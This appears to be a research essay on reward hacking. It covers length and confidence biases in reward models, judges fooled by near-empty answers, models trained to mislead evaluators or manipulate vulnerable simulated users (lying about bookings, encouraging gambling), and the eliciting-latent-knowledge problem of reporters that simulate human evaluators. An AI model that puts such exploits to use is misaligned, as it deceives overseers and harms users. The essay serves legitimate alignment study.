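Some loopholes come with the format of a task, without anyone planting them. If a question has five options and the grader checks only the letter chosen, a blind guess earns full reward one time in five. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) call this a finite-answer-space loophole in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, which studies it on logic questions from the American law school admission test. Guessing meets all the conditions for a fixed exploit, since it takes no skill, has some chance of success on every question and happens from the first step of training.

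GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning behind each response was sound, and responses with unsound reasoning were labelled as exploits. By step 30 of training, 78.3% of responses had that label. The figure probably overstates how much the model had learned to guess, because GPT-5 was instructed to count any material error, missed case or unexplained jump as a failure. An honest attempt that contained a mistake but got lucky would therefore get the same label as a guess.

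Accuracy on new questions fell only slightly, from 45.6% at an intermediate checkpoint to 44.3% after further training, a difference of three questions out of 230. A fine-tuning experiment provides better evidence that rewarding unsound reasoning does harm. The researchers sampled responses with correct final answers and fine-tuned the model on some of them. Accuracy reached 48.3% when they chose the responses at random, and 53.5% when they first filtered out those that looked like exploits.

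For each response, their filter computes the change in the network's parameters that would make the response more likely, compresses this change into a short vector (the "fingerprint") and sorts the vectors into two clusters. A strong language model then inspects 16 responses from each cluster to decide which cluster contains the exploits. On the logic questions, the filter reached an F1 of about 0.8, against roughly 0.6 for TRACE and 0.4 for a monitor. TRACE's lower score makes sense if some of these responses involved real but bad reasoning.

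The same study repeated the leaked-answer experiment in mathematics and measured true accuracy, which counts only answers that stay correct when the leaked answer is wrong. A model trained on clean problems reached 48.4%, while a model trained on problems with leaked answers ended at 5.7%. The second model was still at 30.5% at step 10, but by step 20 exploits made up 92% of its responses. The drop shows that the model had stopped relying on its own work when it saw a leak, but it may still have been able to solve the problems.

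### Length and formatting

The best-known natural blind spot is length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, 2023) examined three RLHF set-ups and found that the rise in reward came largely from longer answers. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the starting models. The study traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which readily learned a preference for length from the human comparisons.

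Length is close to an ideal case for a fixed exploit. Every answer has some length, so the policy constantly tries longer and shorter ones. Formatting is similar. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers reward models' responses to length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text, all of which can be measured by counting characters. If a one-line program can count a feature, a policy can usually produce it with an equally short rule.

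More recent reward models have changed, but they have not always improved. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school arithmetic. For each question, they compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with two correct ones, a concise answer of about 171 words and a padded one of about 477. If a reward model scored only correctness, padding would not change how often it scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

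None of the five did. The oldest, released in 2023, was no better than chance with the concise answers but usually preferred the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. A policy can exploit either bias with a short rule, since "write less" is no harder to learn than "write more".

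All five also penalised hedging. Adding a phrase that admitted uncertainty to a correct answer reduced their accuracy at picking it over wrong answers by 22.6% on average, and all five preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer stated with doubt. "Sound sure" is therefore another rule a policy can apply to any question.

### Judges that accept empty answers

One very crude exploit works on AI judges. In many training set-ups, a language model reads the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and decides whether the response matches the reference. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues trained a policy against such a judge (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025), the run collapsed. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments) and contained no solution, only the kind of phrase that introduces one. The judge kept marking them correct, even though it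 had the reference answer.

Zhao and colleagues then tried ten near-empty responses on several judges, across five sets of questions. The judge from the collapsed run, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, accepted them 66.8% of the time on average. The average was 80.6% for an open model from Meta, 14.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 12.4% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. These judges are no longer the strongest available, and current ones may do better. Still, the same responses worked on models from several companies and on most kinds of question, so the exploit didn't depend on knowing which model was the judge.

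The exploit was also very easy to find. Solutions often open with a phrase that announces them, so the policy already produced the exploit at the start of its normal answers and only had to stop there.

Ordinary checks would have missed the problem, because on normal responses the 72-billion-parameter judge's verdicts agreed closely with people's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Using a larger judge didn't fix it either. Among Qwen models, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined good agreement with fairly few false acceptances, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions had more false acceptances. Asking the judges to reason first sometimes helped and sometimes made things much worse. Removing the question from the judge's prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter model's acceptance rate on school arithmetic from 87.6%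 to zero, so the model had presumably been responding to something other than the match between the response and the reference.

### What is left once the crude exploits are fixed

An obvious objection is that such exploits don't last, because a developer who looks at the outputs will notice that every answer is negative or that the responses have no content. A rule short enough for a policy to find by chance is also usually short enough for a developer to describe and block.

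There is good evidence that blind spots a short rule can exploit can also be detected or reduced. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 opening sentences from real solutions, labelled them as invalid and added them to a judge's training data. The retrained seven-billion-parameter judge accepted ten near-empty responses only 0.1% of the time on average, although none of them had been in the added data, and it still agreed with people on normal answers. Wang, Joshi and colleagues sorted a model's answers into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished them, and it correctly identified the leaked ID numbers. Fein and colleagues reduced length bias by finding and removing the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates padded answers from concise ones. In the oldest model, this cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.611 to 0.067. Average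 accuracy on a general benchmark barely changed across all five models.

So the documented short exploits come disproportionately from blind spots that developers can find and repair. The same research suggests it is only partly true that the remaining blind spots will need complicated exploits.

A short exploit can be hard to remove if it overlaps with good work. The rule "agree with the user" is an example. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could mark correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Removing a single direction did not solve this, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. The bias survives because users are often right, which makes agreement a partly reliable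 sign of a good answer.

A fix can also move the problem elsewhere. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model, with and without a penalty for each token. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions, though not on multiple-choice ones. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty was the cause. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as the pressure to score well shifting from length to confidence, but some of the change may have occurred because shorter answers have less room for caveats.

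They also explain why developers could miss such a shift. A developer usually tests a repaired reward model on a fixed collection of answers, but the policy trains on its own answers, which the repair has changed. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed collection alone can distinguish a removed bias from one that has moved to another feature, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it. Similarly, the AI judges that accepted empty responses had agreed with people on normal ones. To find a bias that has moved, developers have to examine what a policy produces after training against the repaired evaluator and measure features other than the one they repaired.

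*BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models' preferences for several such features: length, appeals to authority, attractive presentation, assertiveness, flattery, emotional tone and concreteness. A policy can add most of these to nearly any answer without predicting anything about its evaluator. So fixing the crudest blind spots pushes a policy towards tailored exploits only if no general feature like these is still overrated. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found that none came with the evidence needed to show that the bias was gone and had not just moved elsewhere.

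## When does exploitation require a model of the evaluator?

Features such as length or a confident tone raise the score with most raters, but some defects escape only some raters, some of the time. A chemist reading a report on a drug trial will probably notice an impossible dose but may miss a misused statistical test, and a statistician may do the reverse. To gain from such defects, a policy needs a tailored exploit, which puts each defect where the particular reader will miss it. There is a good argument, though it has gaps, that a tailored exploit is more complex than honest work.

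### Why hiding a defect can be expensive

Whether a rater notices a defect depends on what the rater knows, where they look and how much time they have. The task contains none of this information, so a policy that exploits the rater's blind spots has to predict it. The policy also has to keep the visible parts sound, because one obvious mistake may prompt the rater to check everything else. If the rater can ask questions, an honest policy can answer from the work it has done, but an exploiting policy has to keep its inventions consistent. If it invents a figure, for example, it also has to invent a source, and a follow-up question may call for a date and a sample size that fit the source.

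One can write this as a comparison of effort. Let C be the parts of the work that the rater checks and U the parts that the rater leaves unchecked. An honest policy does real work on both. An exploiting policy does real work on C, fills U with something plausible and has to predict which parts belong to U. It saves effort only if

filler(U) + prediction < work(U).

The exploiting policy is often no simpler for the network to represent than the honest one. Checking a citation on page nine takes the same skill as checking one on page one, so a policy that has the skill for C also has it for U. The exploiting policy has to store that skill plus a rule for when not to use it. Skipping the work may not earn any reward either, unless training penalises effort or the policy can put the saved effort into something the rater will notice.

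### A report with forty citations

Suppose a policy writes a report with 40 citations, and raters have time to open only a few. Ten citations support the summary, and a rater has a 30% chance of opening each one. The other 30 are further back, and a rater has a 2% chance of opening each one. If the policy doesn't check a citation, it can use the saved effort to gain one point elsewhere in the report, but it loses ten points if the citation is bad and the rater finds it. For simplicity, assume every citation the policy doesn't check is bad.

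Leaving a citation unchecked then raises the expected score if the rater opens it less than 10% of the time. A policy that checks nothing saves 40 points but loses 36, because the rater finds 3.6 bad citations on average, for a net gain of 4. A policy that checks only the summary's citations saves 30 points and loses 6, for a net gain of 24.

Now suppose only half the raters behave like this. The other half skip the summary and spot-check the back of the report, opening each summary citation with probability 2% and each other citation with probability 12%. The best policy then depends on which kind of rater reads the report.

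| Policy | What it must know | What it must do for each citation | Gain, first kind of rater only | Gain, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | How to find and read sources | Find a source, read it, confirm that it supports the claim | 0 | 0 |
| Check nothing | What a plausible source looks like | Attach one | 4 | 3 |
| Check only the summary | Both of the above | Note where the claim is, then check or attach | 24 | 9 |
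| Tailor to the rater | All of the above, how to recognise each kind of rater and where each kind looks | Predict whether this rater will open it, then check or attach | 24 | 16 |

Adding an evaluator model to the rule about the summary gains 7 points when there are two kinds of rater and the policy can tell them apart, but nothing when it can't or when there is only one kind. In ordinary RLHF, the policy usually can't tell raters apart. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) points out that a model generally has no information about the paid annotator who will score it, so it can use only exploits that work on average across annotators. Someone who rates a chatbot during their own conversation with it reveals much more about themselves.

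The policy that checks only the summary needs the whole honest skill but no model of the evaluator, because its rule mentions only the position of a claim. A policy that tells each reader what that reader already believes needs a model of the reader but may not need knowledge of the subject. Exploiting an evaluator can therefore require the honest skill without requiring a model of the evaluator, or the reverse.

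### Leaving out the hard part

The claim about honest skill fails when the unchecked part of a task is also the hard part. Suppose a proof has 29 routine steps and one that needs a new idea. A policy can write the routine steps and call the remaining one a standard result. This requires the skills of a good student, while an honest policy may need an idea that takes a mathematician a year to find. Learning to write the routine steps doesn't teach the policy how to find that idea, so in this case the exploit saves capacity as well as effort.

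The policy may not need much information about its raters either. Steps that are hard to find are often hard to check, so most raters are least reliable where faking saves the most work. Factoring is an exception, because the prime factors of a large number are hard to find but anyone can check them by multiplying. The argument from shared skill is therefore strongest for tasks like the citations, where the checked and unchecked parts require the same ability, and weakest where the difficulty is concentrated in a part that raters can't judge.

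### Finding the boundary without predicting it

Training can also fit a policy to its evaluator's blind spots without the policy predicting anything. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written conversation with John Wentworth, Eli Tyre says that when raters score a system's own outputs, they penalise the misrepresentations they catch and reward the ones they miss. This can turn accidental misrepresentation into increasingly sophisticated deception.

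Suppose a policy occasionally makes 20 kinds of mistake, and its raters reliably catch 19 of them. Training makes those 19 rarer. If the twentieth makes answers look better, training makes it more common. The mistakes that survive are the kind the raters miss. This doesn't require the policy to have a model of the raters, because training has only changed how often it makes each mistake.

A few habits can store a simple boundary, but a complicated one takes many. With 20 kinds of mistake and 50 kinds of rater, there are 1,000 combinations, and a policy that relied on habits would have to try each of them in training. A policy that had learned that people notice errors in their own field could handle many of these combinations, including ones it had never met. A model of the evaluator is therefore the shorter description when blind spots vary a lot but have a common cause. A general exception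 clause was shorter than a list of wrong labels for the same reason.

One could test for this difference by changing the evaluator in a way that the policy can see. A policy that models the evaluator could adjust at once, while one that relies on habits would need more training.

### What Tyre and Wentworth disagree about

Wentworth distinguishes between having a concept and pursuing it. He expects a system to develop something like the human concept of happiness even without labelled examples. But if developers then train it hard on ratings of how happy people seem, he expects it to pursue its concept of the rating process instead, because doing so earns more reward wherever the two concepts differ.

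This argument doesn't depend on exploitation being simpler than honest work. In answer to a question about omniscient raters, Wentworth says that if raters never made mistakes, high ratings and happy people would always coincide in training, and other factors, such as a simplicity prior, would help decide which one the system pursued. With fallible raters the two sometimes differ, and the reward then favours the ratings. The argument does require the system to have an accurate concept of the rating process and to act on it in enough of those cases.

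Tyre accepts much of this for a system that already has such a concept, but has doubts about earlier training, before the system has a clear picture of its raters. He hopes that it will generalise from penalties for stabbing, shooting and freezing people to a rule against violating their bodily autonomy. He notes that this requires the system to generalise, but not too much. If it generalises too little, it may learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives but see nothing wrong with using birch-handled ones. If it generalises too far, it may explain all the penalties by the process that produced them, and the rule about bodily autonomy would no longer protect anyone.

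He also sees how the middle position could fail. A theory of the rating process predicts every reward at least as well as a plain rule about harm does, so with enough training the evidence should favour the theory. He says this argument doesn't convince him intuitively. The theory gains support only in cases where the two make different predictions. Those cases may be rare, and training may end or the model may settle into a habit before enough of them occur.

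Wentworth replies that, roughly, general intelligence comes mostly from modelling and search over internal concepts, and less from built-in urges. Tyre answers that GPT-4 seems fairly general to him, and he guesses that it is closer to a pile of overlapping heuristics. Neither offers evidence from inside a network. Their disagreement matters here because a pile of heuristics can contain many exploits without containing a model of the evaluator.

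Tyre also suggests that people would lie and calculate their personal advantage much more if they had more computational capacity. Both take a lot of computation, which gives others a chance to catch people doing them, so actually caring about one's friends can compete with constant calculation. He expects this limit to offer less protection against AI systems with far more capacity, though he thinks some problems will still require too much computation for a system of any size to work out properly.

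The comparison supports the claim that tailored exploits require a lot of calculation, but it is about friends. A friend can compare what someone says today with what they said last year, while an annotator usually sees one answer for a few minutes, so a lie to an annotator has to stay consistent with much less. A policy that pads its answers or sounds confident doesn't need to calculate anything.

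### Is bribing the evaluator a simple idea?

Wentworth had a related argument with the blogger Zack Davis, who had written a dialogue about AI between an optimist and a pessimist. They continued the dialogue in the comments, with Davis writing as the optimist and Wentworth as the pessimist, though Wentworth noted that he wouldn't necessarily say everything his character did.

In their example, a person who labels videos receives one offering $100 to label it as an apple. Wentworth's character said that a system doesn't need to be very intelligent to predict that the offer will work. People think of this hypothesis easily, so any learner with a similar simplicity prior would find it too.

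Davis's character agreed that the idea of bribing raters is easy to come up with. When asked how to get good ratings, GPT-4 had listed incentives for mislabelling as the seventh of eight suggestions. But a trained assistant that can describe bribery doesn't necessarily try it. Davis's character thought that spontaneous bribes would be a large departure from the starting model's behaviour, and RLHF penalises such departures. A later reply objected that web text contains plenty of promises and threats, so the starting model wouldn't give them a near-zero probability.

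The two characters are partly answering different questions. Wentworth's claim is about predicting a label when the offer is already in the video. Davis's is about a policy making the offer, and the policy gets no reward for that until it tries the offer and it works.

Wentworth's character said that language models don't threaten or bribe their raters because raters know the model is unlikely to hurt or pay them. He recalled a scouting exercise in which each person had to talk a partner into opening a closed fist. Threats and empty promises failed. As he remembered it, only two people succeeded. One handed over a dollar, and the other, Wentworth himself, tricked his partner into thinking the exercise was over. He concluded that the effective exploits are less obvious ones, such as detailed citations that nobody has time to check.

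This is a plausible answer, but it weakens the argument from simplicity. A bribe is simple to describe, but it fails on a rater who doesn't believe the offer. Wentworth's trick worked because he could judge what his partner would believe at that moment. Unchecked citations are simple and effective, but they are a fixed exploit that needs no model of the rater. Neither example shows that a policy can find an effective tailored exploit as easily as it can describe a crude one.

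### What evaluators missed after RLHF

Experiments can show whether trained policies have learned more than general habits. The two best known are from 2024 and used small models, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

Wen and colleagues studied both what their evaluators missed and how often they missed it. In the reading task, a seven-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. The researchers sampled 250 questions per task and collected verdicts on outputs from before and after RLHF.

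| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on ratings of this task | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general votes about chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved, and overall approval and approval of wrong outputs both rose much less. The effect therefore came mainly from flaws in the reward, not from reinforcement learning as such.

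The programming reward imitated how people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program, but evaluators noticed only that the earlier model's program was wrong. The less correct program was more convincing, which counts against the idea that a policy must nearly master a task before it can fake it.

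Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write and exploit them. An explanation that assumes less about the model is that training rewarded programs for handling easy inputs, and people also test on easy inputs. A policy that gets these inputs right will pass both the training tests and people's tests without representing anyone who writes them.

The other changes fit this explanation. The wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on running tests instead of reading the code. They also contained fewer of the boundary-case errors that people look for first. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and stopped arguing for both answers at once. All of these could be habits that make any wrong answer more persuasive, and the model had no information about which evaluator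 it would get.

### Doubts about the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) review the original paper's code and argue that major bugs may explain a large part of its findings. They say the bugs made the training set-up unrealistic and highly prone to exploitation. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims.

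The critics call this evidence only partial in the full critique, but think the bugs alone are enough to threaten the conclusions. In the version on the forum LessWrong, they add that the findings provide little evidence about how far standard training on annotators' ratings leads models to mislead people.

If they are right, the experiment is much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it appears from its figures. People did approve the incorrect outputs, so those outputs still illustrate how a crude policy can deceive a careful reader. But we can't infer from them that a normal training run would have favoured such a policy over an honest one.

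The criticism also affects the study by Williams and colleagues, which Carroll co-led. The study included no experiments with real users and cited the experiment by Wen and colleagues as adding credibility to its own simulations.

### Singling out the users who can be gamed

Williams and colleagues gave a model more information about its evaluators. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on feedback from simulated users. A second language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down.

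In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling, drinking or theft. Some users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behaviour, while the rest did not. Each message came with a user profile, and the profiles of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everyone else. Standard tests for toxicity and for flattering or agreeing with users did not contain the cue that the exploit depended on, and the trained model's scores on them were no different from the original model's.

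Williams and colleagues ran further experiments, with half the users gameable, which suggest that this behaviour doesn't come from an understanding of vulnerable people. In one, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. Gameable users had traits such as a lucky red armband, and the others had traits such as a blue stress ball. The model learned to exploit the red group faster than it had learned to exploit users described as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first, so it tried fewer harmful replies.

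In this training set, a preference for red predicted how someone would judge advice on gambling, though the two are otherwise unrelated. "Encourage users who like red" is a conditional heuristic, a rule that ties a behaviour to a cue. By following it, the policy could treat evaluators differently without predicting any evaluator's verdict.

Another experiment removed the cue by having both kinds of user begin with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their later messages. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with non-gameable users. The model had to make some inference about the user, and its errors show that this inference was rough.

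Such errors matter more when gameable users are rare. If only 2% of users were gameable and the same rates held, the model would behave harmfully towards 21.1% of all users, made up of 1.5% who were gameable and 19.6% who were not. About 93% of its harmful conversations would then be with people who penalised them. Training would presumably make it more selective. If a successful exploit gained as much as a failed one lost, exploiting would produce a net gain only when the evidence that a user was gameable was more than 49 times as likely to come from a gameable user as from another. In the main experiment, the model got that evidence in advance from the profile.

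An experiment by Williams and colleagues shows how a policy can learn to exploit what a filter misses without being told what that is. They trained a chatbot with a booking tool that always failed, and it learned to tell users that their bookings had succeeded. They then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This model could see the failed tool calls and was instructed to treat hidden errors as deception. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, for example by questioning their choice of destination. The filter removed many of the obvious lies but let through the subtler persuasion, which is enough to explain the change without assuming that the chatbot had a model of the filter.

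The best evidence that the therapy model used more than conditional heuristics is the reasoning it wrote in a private scratchpad. It reasoned differently about the same user depending on whether the profile described them as gullible or independent. It sometimes mentioned the right reasons for treating gullible and independent users differently, although training had never rewarded it for explaining itself. But it almost always wrote that it was acting for the user's own good, and it sometimes misread the profile to justify the reply that training had rewarded. Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its reply.

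Neither study establishes that its policy contained a model of the evaluator. Conditional heuristics can explain most of what Williams and colleagues observed, and the results of Wen and colleagues don't require even those. In the colour experiment, one could test for an evaluator model by adding a line to the profile of a user who likes red, saying that this person gives high ratings only to blunt advice against gambling. If the chatbot still encouraged the user to gamble, it would be following the colour. If it changed its advice without further training, and a similar line about something irrelevant to ratings had no effect, that would be evidence that it was using a prediction of the user's rating.

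## Can predicting the evaluator be simpler than reporting the truth?

The case against tailored exploits is that they require a model of the evaluator in addition to the skill for the task. This assumes that a system can easily report what it has worked out. The assumption is reasonable for a citation, where an honest report only has to state whether the source supports the claim. But a system may represent the world very differently from the way people do. It would then have to translate what it has worked out into people's terms to report it honestly, and predicting what people would say might be simpler.

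### Two ways to produce the same labels

Paul Christiano's 2015 blog post *Two Kinds of Generalization* discussed an early version of this problem. It compared a system that predicts which label a person would give with one that models the world as the person does. Suppose people label photographs of mushrooms as edible or poisonous by pressing one of two buttons. The first system predicts which label the computer will record. The second applies the person's own ideas about caps, gills and colours to the mushroom. The two agree on ordinary photographs, but if a button sticks and the computer records the wrong label, only the first system predicts that label.

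The first system may be simpler if we measure simplicity by program length. It could be a program that contains a compact description of how the whole world works, including people. It would then need only a brief extra instruction to pick out the labeller and read off the label, while the second system needs a separate statement of what the person thinks about mushrooms. The first program might take a very long time to run, but program length doesn't measure running time.

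Preferring small circuits may favour the second system, because a circuit needs gates for every step of a calculation. Simulating a person who looks at a photograph, reaches a judgement and presses a button takes more gates than reaching the judgement alone.

Even the second system has no more information about mushrooms than the person does. The question is harder when the system has information that its evaluators lack.

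### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, took up that harder case for the Alignment Research Center, an organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. People can watch the room through a camera, but many of the system's plans are too complicated for them to follow. The system chooses its actions like this:

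1. A network called the predictor takes in what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions. It outputs the video that the camera would show next.
2. People judge whether the outcome in such videos looks good, and another model learns to predict their judgements.
3. A search procedure compares many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted video looks good.

The blind spot is anything the camera doesn't show. A plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, scores as well as a plan that stops the thief. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the system finds ways around them.

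They would rather ask the system what happened. The predictor has to account for tampering somewhere in its computation to predict what a camera will show after someone tampers with it. Another network, the reporter, could read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a reporter to give the answers the predictor has, in effect, already computed.

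Once a false picture hides the room from the camera, what happens to the diamond may not affect the video. The predictor then doesn't need to compute it, so a reporter might not find it there. But the tampering does affect the video, and a true answer about the tampering is enough for people to reject the plan.

### Two reporters with the same score

The natural way to train a reporter is to use cases that people can judge with confidence. Developers could let a weak AI system run the vault, so that people understand every action and can easily spot tampering. They would then hope that the reporter still answers truthfully when a stronger system runs the vault.

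To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net. This is a set of variables, with arrows showing which ones depend on which, from which one can calculate how likely each value is given the values already known. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A person's net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". Two very different reporters could do well in training:

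- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. To say where the diamond is, it looks through the points in space until it finds the diamond, then checks which of the person's options covers that point.
- The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

The simulator predicts the evaluator's answer and gives it as its own. If people mislabel even one training case, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator does, because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels. Both reporters then get perfect scores, so something other than the labels, such as a simplicity prior, has to determine which one training produces.

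When a plan fools the camera so well that no person could tell, the translator reports the tampering but the simulator reports that all is well. With the simulator, the search procedure therefore goes back to favouring plans that fool people.

### Where the costs cross

The translator looks simpler at first. It needs to find a few human concepts in the predictor's state, while the simulator needs a person's whole model of the world, a method of reasoning with it and a way to extract the video. The translator's advantage should be even larger if the reporter answers only one kind of question, since the simulator would still need most of the person's model.

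But the simulator's complexity depends on the person's model and doesn't increase as the predictor grows, while the translator's can. If the predictor represents solid objects, the translator can find the diamond easily. If it represents molecules, the translator also has to specify which arrangements of molecules count as a diamond, and if it represents atoms or fields, the translator needs further layers of definitions.

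The bit counts in this table are invented to show how the ranking could change. They are based on the assumption that the translator takes 20 million bits plus 0.1% of the predictor's length, and that the simulator always takes 200 million bits.

| Predictor (millions of bits, invented) | Direct translator | Human simulator | Simpler reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21 | 200 | Translator |
| 10,000 | 30 | 200 | Translator |
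| 100,000 | 120 | 200 | Translator |
| 180,000 | 200 | 200 | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 1,020 | 200 | Simulator |

A translator can be much shorter than the predictor it reads and still be longer than the simulator, so it doesn't help much to argue that a translator can't be more complicated than its predictor. Even if the translator's length grew by only 0.01% of the predictor's length, it would still become longer than the simulator, though ten times later.

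The translator's complexity might also stop growing before it reaches the simulator's. Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example isn't particularly realistic and that nobody could extend it forever, since the physical world has only finite complexity. They expect the worst mismatches to be messier than extra layers of physics, and they find it plausible that translation is already quite complex for existing networks, though they didn't measure this.

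The simulator may also get longer as the predictor grows. Developers with more computing power for the predictor can also provide more AI assistance to the people who label the data, and the simulator then has to reproduce the conclusions of better-informed people. If this added 0.2% of the predictor's length to the simulator's length, the translator would be simpler at every size of predictor. However, there may be a limit to how complicated an explanation people can understand, and the simulator would stop getting longer once they reached it.

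Which is simpler also depends on what the network has already learned. A network trained only on video of the vault may have no model of a person, so a simulator would have to include one. A language model has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so simulating a person might take only a short instruction to use what it has already learned. It has also learned many human concepts from that writing, which should make translation simpler too. We can't tell from the table which effect is larger.

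### A simulator that reasons better than people do

Training on better labels seems to penalise a reporter that simulates the evaluator. Suppose one person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then labels the result. The camera's software might have a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of three and uses one of them. The observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one as long as the predictor has detected the trick.

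Christiano and colleagues answer with an improved counterexample. The new simulator keeps the human concepts but not the human's limited attention. It does the best inference it can from the predicted video, like an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. It misses the operator's tricks only when the predictor misses them too, and then the translator also gets them wrong, so the new labels no longer favour the translator.

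The improved simulator still fails when a plan depends on something that the human concepts leave out. For example, a plan might exploit an effect in transistors that corrupts a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the physics. AI assistants could research such effects and teach people about them, but gradient descent may find useful patterns more easily than any research that people can follow, just as a network can predict how a protein folds without providing an explanation. If so, the predictor will still outperform the simulator, even if the simulator does its best inference with the best concepts people can practically acquire.

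The improved simulator in this counterexample may need a great deal of computation, while the first only had to reason as well as an ordinary person. This could give the translator an advantage.

### Penalties on the reporter

If the labels can't distinguish the two reporters, training might still penalise something about how the simulator works. The simplest choice is to penalise complexity, which common techniques such as weight decay or early stopping could do. This penalty favours the translator while the predictor is small, but favours the simulator once the predictor is large enough to make the translator the more complex of the two.

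A penalty on computation is more promising, because the translator can reuse the extensive inference the predictor has already done to produce its video, while the improved simulator has to start from the video itself. Suppose, again with invented figures, that reading an answer off the predictor's state takes 1,000 units of computation, and working it out from the video takes 500 units in an easy case and 50,000 in a hard one. The translator uses less computation on average than the simulator if more than about 1% of the training cases are hard.

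This works only if people know the right answers in the hard cases, since otherwise the simulator isn't penalized for guessing. The predictor must have solved those cases too. An encrypted message, for example, is hard to read, but both reporters may be equally unable to read it. If the training cases are all fairly easy, the simulator needs only a fixed amount of computation, while the translator might have to search through trillions of variables. Christiano and colleagues think this counterexample is much more hopeful than the earlier ones, because a clever choice of training cases might overcome it.

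They also considered when each reporter could stop. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond, but the simulator seems to need the predicted video, which comes at the end of the predictor's computation. A penalty for using late results should therefore favour the translator.

However, a reporter can sometimes work out what people will believe before working out what is true. For example, a robber might first rig the camera so that it always shows the diamond, then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. The reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think it is.

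Another difference is that a translator, like a dictionary for one language, gives nonsense when attached to a different predictor, while the simulator works with any predictor that outputs video. Training could penalise reporters that work with many predictors. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking that it has the expected predictor and giving nonsense if it doesn't. This check takes little work if the predictor has a short description. A simulation of low-level physics could have a short description, because every atom obeys the same laws, and still have so many variables that translation takes a lot of work.

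### Checking answers against each other

A simulator judges each case separately, so its answers may be inconsistent. Suppose two plans are almost identical, but the tampering is visible in only one of the two videos. If the reporter describes tampering only for that video, people might suspect that it is a simulator.

Training could check random sets of cases and penalise such inconsistencies. If each check compares five cases out of a thousand, there are about eight trillion possible checks, too many for the reporter to prepare for one at a time. Answering truthfully could then take the least work.

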